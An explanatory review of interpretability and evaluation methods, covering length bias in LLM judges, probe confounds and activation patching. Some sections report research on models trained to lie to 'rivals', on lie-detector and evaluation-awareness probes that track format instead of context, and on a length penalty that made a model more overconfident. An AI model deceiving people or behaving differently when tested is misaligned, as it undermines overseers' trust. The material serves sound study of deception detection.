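Two studies seem to disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs of answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that the right verdict was a tie. The study's bias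 score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias score on expanded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of the bias score is up to 0.14, so the figures for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not. The disagreement may arise because length acts as a tie-breaker and matters less in ordinary pairs where one answer is clearly better. The correlations are also oddly small, given that chance alone produces a standard error of about 0.02 over 2,391 pairs and that more informative answers should win somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues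 used only one set of judging instructions, so their result is weak evidence that the bias has gone.

Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Using padded and truncated pairs together shows whether a judge that ignores padding still gives credit for completeness.

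Preferences about length matter more in a *reward model*, which scores answers during training and so shapes the model being trained. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice ones. Training without the penalty caused neither the more confident tone nor the drop in accuracy.

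Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from one cue to a related one. A simpler explanation for part of it is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a model can shorten its answers by leaving them out. Either way, checking length alone would have made the penalty look successful. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another cue, and they recommend tracking several features in the retrained model's answers. None of the 30 published works on mitigation they reviewed reported the evidence needed to make that distinction.

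### Lengthening the input but not the problem

Long inputs tend to contain harder problems, with more facts to find and combine. To separate length from difficulty, researchers can keep a problem the same and add irrelevant text around it. Suppose a model gets the following scores on problems with one or four reasoning steps, each presented alone and inside a long document:

| | 200 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
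|---|---|---|
| One step | 98% | 95% |
| Four steps | 90% | 62% |

Accuracy falls 36 points, from 98% on short one-step problems to 62% on long multi-step ones. In the crossed design, length alone lowers accuracy by 3 points on one-step problems, and extra steps alone lower it by 8 on short inputs. The other 25 points are lost only when a problem is both long and multi-step. A test set with only short one-step and long multi-step problems would show the same 36-point drop, but couldn't separate the effect of length from that of extra steps.

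Added text about pens and numbers could make the pens question harder by introducing competing facts, so researchers have to either keep the filler off the problem's subject or deliberately vary how similar it is. Adding text also changes where the problem appears, and a model may use the beginning or end of an input better than the middle. Placing the problem at each position equally often, at every length, separates the effect of position from that of length. Researchers can also fill the space with copies of the problem, which leaves no irrelevant text to search through, so distraction can't explain any drop in accuracy that remains.

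### Averages and maxima over tokens

A probe usually needs one list of numbers per text, but a model produces one per token. Researchers often *pool* these activations by taking the average or the maximum over tokens, and either method can make the result depend on the text's length.

In many language models, some activations are far larger at the first token than elsewhere. Suppose one of these activations is 100 at the first token and zero at the rest. Its average is 10 for a text of 10 tokens and 5 for a text of 20, so a linear probe can infer length from the average.

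The maximum has a different problem because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. A probe that responds at random to 5% of tokens has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of responding at least once in a text of n tokens, which is 10% for two tokens and 43% for eleven. If one response is enough to flag a text, this probe would appear to detect hallucinations on answers with lengths like HaluEval's.

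Averaging activations over the same number of tokens from every text removes these particular effects, as does using a single token's activations. But a study of output length found that even one token's activations can carry information about length. Fitting a classifier on token count alone helps show how much of the probe's accuracy length could explain.

### A baseline that sees only the prompt

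*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. An accurate prediction in the middle of an answer could mean that the model's activations encode its progress, or that the answer's length was already predictable from the prompt, since "Count from 0 to 300" needs a longer answer than "Count from 0 to 3".

They therefore fitted a second probe that predicts the total length from the last token of the prompt. The baseline takes this prediction and subtracts one for each token written, without looking at any later activations. On GSM8K problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the average errors were:

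| Prediction of the remaining length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always the median | 70.2 |
| Prompt-only estimate, counting down | 44.0 |
| Probe reading each token | 36.6 |

The probe reduces the error by 33.6 tokens compared with the median, but the countdown alone reduces it by 26.1. Only the remaining 7.5 tokens are evidence that activations in the middle of an answer add something. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in 2 and did worse in 5.

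Merzouk and colleagues also checked how much of the prompt-only estimate came from the prompt's surface. A regression on the prompt's length and words predicted total length with an error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the median and 42.3 for the prompt-only probe. The regression therefore achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median without using anything from inside the model.

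## How do probing studies separate a concept from what goes along with it?

A probe's accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can predict a label from a model's activations. But the activations also carry a lot of information about the text's length, format, topic and wording, and if any of this correlates with the label, the probe can use it. In Merzouk and colleagues' study of answer length, using the prompt's length and words gave about half the improvement that probing the model's activations did.

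A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that best reproduce the labels. If every true statement in the fitting data is long and every false one is short, the labels for truth and length are identical, so fitting a probe for truth gives the same weights as fitting one for length.

Less extreme cases are common. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe could predict "noun" or "verb" by identifying the word, even if the model had no separate representation of nouns and verbs.

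### Control tasks

An older check addresses a different worry, that the probe has just learned the task instead of finding structure in the model's activations. As Shen and colleagues recount, John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in 2019 that ruling this out requires a *control task*. To check a probe for grammatical categories, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "dog" might always be category 3 and "run" always category 7, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Nothing about language predicts the labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which one goes with each word. If a flexible probe gets 97% of the real categories right and 95% of the random ones, most of its success could come from memorising words. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the probe has found structure in the activations.

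A control with random labels can't show whether a probe uses a concept or something correlated with it, because random labels correlate with neither. In the statements above, truth and length always agree, so a probe that picks up only length gets 100% on the truth labels. If the researcher labels the statements at random, a probe trained on those labels gets about 50% on new statements. The gap between the two probes is as large as it can be, even though the first one uses only length.

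A random direction in the activations, used as a control, has the same limitation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an internal distinction between being tested and being used. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They then used this direction to separate real user chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models.

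Heidari and colleagues also tried a random probe, and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. This control suggests that an arbitrary direction wouldn't separate benchmark questions from user chats as well. But the two also differ in subject, wording and layout, and a direction that picked up any of these differences could also beat a random one.

### Text-only baselines and misleading cues

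A more informative comparison is with a classifier that uses the text and nothing from inside the model. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations, before it starts to reply, contain information about what a user's request will require. They gave each request three yes-or-no labels, which together make eight classes: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any computation, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B on 1,600 requests, 200 from each class, and three text-only classifiers to the same requests. The first used a bag of words, made up of single words and adjacent pairs regardless of their position in the sentence. The second added short sequences of letters, and the third used sentence embeddings from a separate model, E5.

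They also made a test set of 220 requests with misleading wording. One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many the report lists. The title suggests that the answer requires looking up a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The table gives the share of requests with all three labels correct. Guessing would get 12.5% on the ordinary test set.

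| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

A classifier that ignores most word order gets 83.3%, so the probe's 94.0% is not by itself strong evidence that Llama works out what a request requires. The misleading requests provide better evidence. On them, the probe's lead over the best text-only classifier grows from 8 points to 22, so it must be using something that the baselines don't capture. The probe's own score also fell by 34 points, so it probably relies on some of the same cues, though part of the drop could come from the requests being odd. GPT-5 wrote them, and another model checked that each had an identifiable misleading cue.

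The loss in accuracy varied by label. Each misleading request targets one of the three labels, and the probe's accuracy on the targeted label was 73% for outside information, 67% for computation and 97% for changes to the world. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because Choo and colleagues assigned that label strictly by the verbs in the request ("find a hotel" never counts as a booking), so a probe that detects certain verbs should do well. The bag-of-words model got 79% of these requests right.

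Text-only baselines become harder to interpret as they get stronger. A good enough text encoder might itself infer what a request requires, so if it matched the probe's performance, that wouldn't mean the probe was using surface cues.

### Crossing context with format

Misleading requests help when the researcher can guess the cue. For evaluation awareness, format is an obvious suspect. Researchers have usually fitted evaluation-awareness probes to distinguish benchmark questions from user chats, and benchmark questions have a distinctive format, often with lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed the context (test or deployment) with the format (benchmark or casual) to separate the two.

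The test prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the casual deployment prompts were the first messages of chats in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. A standard study would use just these two groups. A language model produced the deployment prompts in benchmark format by rewriting suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual test prompts were the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

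Devbunova fitted one probe to Llama 3.1 8B using only the two standard cells, and another using all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as a test.

| Context | Format | Fitted on two cells | Fitted on four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

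The two-cell probe followed format almost perfectly. It looks like an excellent detector of tests on the two cells it was fitted on, but with equal numbers of prompts in all four cells, it would be right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the two standard cells on it. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chats 113, so Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chats from each, which gave 1,076 prompts per cell. Formal language doesn't explain the result either, because the probe classified almost none of the chats as tests after a language model rewrote them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout.

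Rewriting the prompts into benchmark format introduced a new cue, because some of the rewrites contained a filled-in answer, which real benchmark questions lack. These answers hid part of the format effect. With the answers left in, the two-cell probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, compared with 94–95% without them.

The four-cell probe's success is harder to interpret, because the source of the text still predicts the label even though format no longer does. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither test cell does, so a probe could separate deployment prompts from test prompts by what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. Devbunova held out 20% of the prompts for testing, but they came from the same sources. The casual test cell, which Devbunova describes as a proxy, is also a weak example of a test, since the opening turn of a dialogue needn't contain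 a question or any hint of an examiner. Testing the probe on chats and casual test prompts from new sources would be a fairer check of whether it had learned about context. The two-cell probe's failure doesn't depend on where the text came from or how well the casual cell represents a test.

Models' own answers can also follow format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to judge whether each of the same crossed prompts was a test. The best AUROC was 0.622. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed set because it judged nearly everything in benchmark format to be a test.

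Nayan and colleagues also present evidence in favour of probes. They fitted probes to a different set of prompts and tested them on reworded versions of held-out ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewording made a model's own answers much worse. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. The result shows that the probes don't rely on exact phrasing, but rewording both kinds of prompt doesn't remove any other difference between them, such as subject matter. A crossed set, by contrast, makes the suspected cue point to the wrong answer on half of the items.

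### When two labels are the same in the fitting data

Developers want to use truth probes to detect when a model lies, but they may only have examples of it answering honestly. In those examples, what is true is also what the model is supposed to say, so adding more of them can't separate the two.

Jayabahu studied this with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, using a code such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes every time so that the letter doesn't correlate with the bit.

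| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. Fitting a probe to one is therefore the same calculation as fitting it to the other. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

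To see why, take any fixed probe and pick one rival trial where the bit is 1 and one where it is 0. Call their scores s₁ and s₀. As a detector of the true bit, the probe ranks this pair correctly if s₁ > s₀, and a tie counts as half. So

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so as a detector of the prescribed answer the probe is correct if s₀ > s₁:

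AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

Either one score is higher or they tie, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and layer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Because the prescribed answer on those trials is always the false one, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe could therefore be detecting what the model is supposed to say, so its low AUROC for truth doesn't show that training taught the model to hide or discard the truth.

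When ally and rival trials are combined, the labels differ on about half of the data. A probe fitted on both kinds of trials scored 1.000 for truth on the same held-out rival trials in all three runs, so the information about truth was still there.

As Jayabahu points out, the mixed and ally fits differ in the number of examples as well as the kind. The mixed fit used 700 examples and the ally fit about 350, and no comparison used equal numbers. The extra examples probably explain little of the difference in results, since more ally trials would have the same ambiguous labels.

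Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would also rank the rival trials correctly, but would rank the ally trials backwards. The mixed probe is fitted to both kinds of trial, so it has to work on both. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can produce that pattern. A linear probe that succeeds on both must use something else in the activations, such as a separate record of the bit. Jayabahu didn't keep the scores on held-out ally trials, so the mixed probe's success on both is likely but unconfirmed.

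Identical labels don't always make an ally-fitted probe fail. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and ally-fitted probes on those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 different instructions to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on ally trials under one instruction, then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. Refitting the probe for each instruction gave scores from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the frozen and refitted probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, so testing them on more honest answers would not have shown which to trust. On the same set of rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080.

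Frozen probes sometimes do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu moved mixed-fitted probes from the game to a related task without refitting them, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

Another problem is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. In the related task, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. Both the longer queue and the rule ("fewer" or "more") vary, so neither predicts the bit alone. In a version of Gemma 2 9B with instructions to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay is good evidence against simple copying. But these models deceived rivals only some of the time, so reliable lying combined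 with a near-zero probe has been shown only for stated bits.

Even a probe with perfect accuracy may detect something the model doesn't use when it answers. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Lie detectors against three rival concepts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* looks for concepts that published probes may detect instead of truth. It covers eight probes, one of them in two versions. Its main data are 8,916 answers to yes/no questions, half from a model acting as a normal assistant and half from the same model playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant.

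If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, the prompt alone gives away the label, because only the personas give false answers. The researchers therefore also put both answers after the persona prompt. Three further tests make truth run against one other concept:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers, and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds the wrong answer more probable.
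- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't require the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer has the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer has the right ones, "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, counting true answers as the positive items.

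| Fitting data | Own prompt | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
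| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

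Six of the nine older probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed its own prompt. When the persona prompt came before both answers, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of the probe fitted on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt barely changed, which makes sense because the prompt couldn't predict the label in its fitting data. Yet that probe scored 0.032 on the compliance test, because pairing the replies had removed the prompt as a cue but left another.

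Eight of the nine scored below 0.5 on compliance. The ninth scored 0.956, but it also scored 0.000 on persona belief and 0.196 in the first column, so it seems to point the wrong way in general rather than to be unaffected by the cue.

The new probe's fitting data resemble those of the statements-in-a-chat probe, with a third topic and one new kind of item. In the new items, which make up a third of the data, the prompt tells the model to answer a factual question incorrectly, but the labels still mark whether the answer is true. The true answer is therefore both disobedient and improbable. If true statements count as compliant in the rest of the data, truth and compliance agree on two-thirds of the items, a correlation of about 0.33. Compliance would then still be informative, but a probe that relied on it alone would get a third of the items wrong.

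Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising because the fitting data contained the same conflicts. The persona answers are a better test because the fitting data contained no such personas. The score on those answers rose from 0.885 to 0.976. The new probe also scored at least 0.900 on two Gemma models with both arrangements of prompts.

There are probably other confounding concepts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all three special tests, but only 0.171 with the persona prompt before both answers. Something other than likelihood, persona belief and this kind of compliance must have caused the low score.

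Another set of tests uses only text that its designers consider honest. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) applied two deception probes, one fitted on paired instructions and the other on role-play, to sarcasm, translations of deceptive lines and an actor's recital of such lines. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues recommend checking that two contrasted kinds of text don't also differ in incidental ways.

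Some probing work counts a false statement as honest when the model is playing a medieval peasant who would believe it, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labels a medieval physician's false answer as a lie. A probe can't match both labeling rules, so researchers have to choose whether to detect falsehood or an intent to mislead before they can decide which cues to remove.

### How many exceptions does a probe need?

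The new lie detector improved after its developers added items on which a shortcut fails. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) did something similar with diagrams in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*. They showed vision-language models pictures of five labelled, coloured shapes joined by arrows, and fitted probes to the activations for small patches of each picture. One probe had to give the colour of the shape labelled A. It reached 100% on some patches, but only by giving the colour in the patch. A stayed in the same place in the test diagrams, so that colour was always right, and the score was no evidence that the activations identified which shape was A.

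Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without an A, labelled with an extra class, "absent". A probe that just outputs the local colour gets these wrong, so adding them removed the shortcut.

The number of such exceptions needed depends on how easily the probe can pick up each concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied this number in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, each with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then repeated some sentences to create a correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science. Finally, they trained probes on activations from two small models and measured how well each probe's output tracked its own concept.

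The probes' average score held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined. Up to 0.9, they still did better than sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels. For two balanced two-valued concepts, correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to agreement on 75% and 95% of items. The average also includes concepts that the researchers hadn't made to correlate, so scores for the correlated concepts may have started falling at a lower correlation. Real text is also messier than sentences generated from a grammar. Park and colleagues' image probes relied on texture more often as it became more predictive, well before they could no longer recognise the object without it.

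If two concepts have a correlation of 1, the labels alone can't separate them. Mueller and colleagues note that separating them would take a further assumption, though in theory even a couple of exceptions to the correlation can be enough. In practice, if a probe gets 95% of its fitting items right by using the wrong concept, its errors on the rest provide only a weak signal for changing its weights.

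### Controlling by regression

When researchers can't write examples that separate a concept from others that go along with it, they can measure those other concepts and adjust for them statistically, as the length-controlled win rate does with response length for chat models. *Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the activations improve a prediction of grammatical category when the classifier already has the word.

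Shen and colleagues turn the probe around. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a list of known features of the input, using a linear regression. Its error is the share of the variation in the activations that the features leave unexplained:

unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R².

Probing studies drop one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the error grows. If the error grows when they drop the grammatical features but keep the lexical ones, the grammatical features must explain something in the activations that the lexical ones don't.

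Dropping the grammatical features raised the error in both BERT and wav2vec2, a model of speech, though dropping the lexical features raised it more. So, as far as this method can measure, the words don't fully explain why ordinary grammar probes succeed on these models.

A property can be easy to predict from a model's activations and still explain little of their variation. An ordinary probe of wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, adjusted for unequal class sizes. In the encoding probe, however, phonetic features explained more of the variation in activations than the speaker's identity did. In a version of the model trained to identify speakers, phonetic features explained almost none of the variation in the top layers, but an ordinary probe could still identify the sounds from those layers at better than the baseline rate.

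Regression can adjust only for the features it includes, and it adjusts fully only if those features are measured well. Shen and colleagues represent words by fixed embeddings, which are a proxy for the words' form and meaning. If a linear function of these embeddings doesn't capture something about a word that correlates with its grammatical category, the regression attributes the effect to grammar. The results also depend on how many numbers represent each group of features, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the groups.

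Regression doesn't remove the need for exceptions to the correlation either. In an ordinary regression on two features with correlation r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. The factor is 1.3 at r = 0.5 and 5.3 at r = 0.9, and at r = 1 the effects can't be estimated separately.

Researchers can avoid the measurement problem when they can design the inputs. For grammatical category, they could use words such as "watch" and "walk" equally often as nouns and as verbs. The word itself would then carry no information about the category, so they wouldn't need to describe it in numbers. The test would be narrower, though, because it would exclude the many words that have only one category. A regression can include those words, so it is useful for checking whether a result from the designed set also holds in ordinary text.

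## How do input pairs show what a circuit or feature responds to?

A probe can predict a label from activations that the model doesn't use when it answers. To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations and see whether the answer changes. *Activation patching* does this by copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. As with matched pairs in tests of behaviour, what the experiment can detect depends on how the two prompts differ.

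Researchers often use patching to find a *circuit*, the set of parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

### The three runs

A much-studied prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a good model continues with "Mary". The usual procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, has three runs:

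1. **Clean run:** run the model on this prompt and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** run it on a similar prompt with a different answer. If Mary gives the milk, for example, the answer is "John".
3. **Patched run:** run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of one part, such as one attention head, with those from the clean run.

If the model now leans towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for every head shows which have the largest effect.

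The lean is easiest to measure with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The effect of a patch is

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. If D is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

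Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean activations tests whether a part is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted ones tests whether the answer depends on that part. Suppose a head works only when two earlier heads both supply the right information. Restoring just one of them doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either earlier head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one does no harm. Something like this second case occurs in real models, where backup heads can take over when researchers disable the head that normally does the job.

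### What each corruption can trace

The sentence about John and Mary has many possible corruptions. The table lists several from Heimersheim and Nanda, plus one (the third row) that a later benchmark uses.

| First two names | Giver | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | John | Mary | Nothing (the original) |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | The answer's name, but not its position |
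| Mary and John | John | Mary | The answer's position, but not its name |
| John and Mary | Mary | John | The answer's name and its position |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Bob | Every name, but not the pattern |
| John and Mary | Alice | None | The giver's name, and whether any name is repeated |

The first four rows cross two names for the answer with two positions. An experimenter who used only the fourth row couldn't tell whether a head represents the name "Mary" or "the second person mentioned", because both change together. The second and third rows separate the two. The third row needs a different measure, because the right answer is "Mary" in both prompts and the formula's denominator is close to zero. But copying a signal for "the first person mentioned" into the original sentence should still push the model towards the wrong answer, "John".

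Patching between two prompts doesn't reveal the parts of the model that respond to what the prompts share. All six sentences are in English and end where a recipient's name should follow. Some part of the model presumably makes it expect a name there. That part's activations are nearly the same in both runs, so copying them from one run to the other changes almost nothing, and the part looks unimportant even if the model couldn't do the task without it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not a part that only detects that the answer is a country.

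This limitation may explain a disagreement about how models learn from examples in a prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B lists of pairs, such as countries and their capitals, with a separator inside each pair. Their corrupted prompts contained random words but kept the separators and the number of tokens. Cutting the connections through all but the last separator did little harm to performance. An earlier study had set similar connections to zero, found that performance suffered, and proposed that they carry information about the examples. But zeroing also removes any signal that the prompt follows a template, which the corrupted prompts preserve. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the separators in their prompts need not carry anything beyond that signal, but caution that the earlier study used a different separator.

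### Why the tokens have to line up

Patching copies activations from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. If the corrupted prompt replaces "John" with a three-token name, every later word shifts two positions, and a patch meant for "gave" inserts another word's activations. Zhang and Nanda therefore replace key tokens with the same number of related tokens.

Single-token names also make the answer easier to score. A model's logits apply only to the next token, so with longer names the experimenter would have to score the first token of each, which wouldn't distinguish two names that begin with the same token.

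Adding large Gaussian noise to the input embeddings of the key tokens keeps the positions aligned without requiring a second sentence. However, the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any text, so they may disrupt the model in ways that no real sentence would. Unlike swapping two names, adding noise also doesn't isolate a single property.

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise to corrupting them by replacing tokens. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, the peak effect in the early-to-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced tokens. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the two methods picked out different heads, and one head that earlier work had found helpful seemed harmful under noise. On some arithmetic tasks, though, token replacement gave the sharper result. They recommend replacing tokens because it keeps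 the corrupted prompt as natural as the clean one.

### Changing only the instruction

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used tightly matched prompts to find the layer where a model starts to act on an instruction. One prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", then asks for the value of "glyph" in one word. The paired prompt differs only in asking for "fruit", which changes the answer from "sigma" to "orange". The tokens in the two prompts line up, and each prompt contains everything the model needs to answer, so knowledge from training shouldn't matter.

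Pola and Balasubramanian copied the activations at the field's name from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer flipped. In three Llama models, the flip rate was high in the early layers and close to zero after a certain layer. They take this layer as the point where the model stops processing the instruction and starts carrying it out. A more cautious interpretation is that other positions already carry the field's name by then, so changing it at its original position rarely changes the answer. In the largest model, patching the last token of the prompt began to flip answers only after that layer, which fits this interpretation. Neither result shows when the model looks up the value.

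They also ran a control, copying activations from tokens in the list, which are the same in both prompts. This never flipped an answer, but it couldn't have, because Llama models read from left to right and the list comes before the field, so the list's activations are identical in the two runs. A more demanding control would copy the activations at "glyph" from a prompt with the same field but a different list. If the answer stayed the same, merely disturbing that position couldn't explain the flips.

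### Changing only which number wins

Even when a patch changes the answer, it may not be clear why. Suppose a model has to name the larger of 33 and 55, and a patch from a run on 70 and 55 makes it answer 70. The patch may have changed the outcome of the comparison, or it may just have copied the number 70 into the answer.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, tested whether activations carry the larger number's value or its position. They gave Qwen2.5 7B prompts ending in sentences like "The maximum of 70 and 55 is". For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the larger number with one smaller than both, giving "The maximum of 33 and 55 is", so the larger number was now second. When they copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, the model answered 33. The patch had made the model treat the first number as the larger, so it output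 the number in that position.

Hindupur and colleagues therefore scored each patch by the logit for 33 minus the logit for 55. Since 33 isn't in the clean comparison, a patch that only copied 70 couldn't raise its score. Qwen2.5 has a separate token for each digit, so in practice the score compares the first digits, 3 and 5. This means the three numbers must all start with different digits. They also used every set of numbers in both orders.

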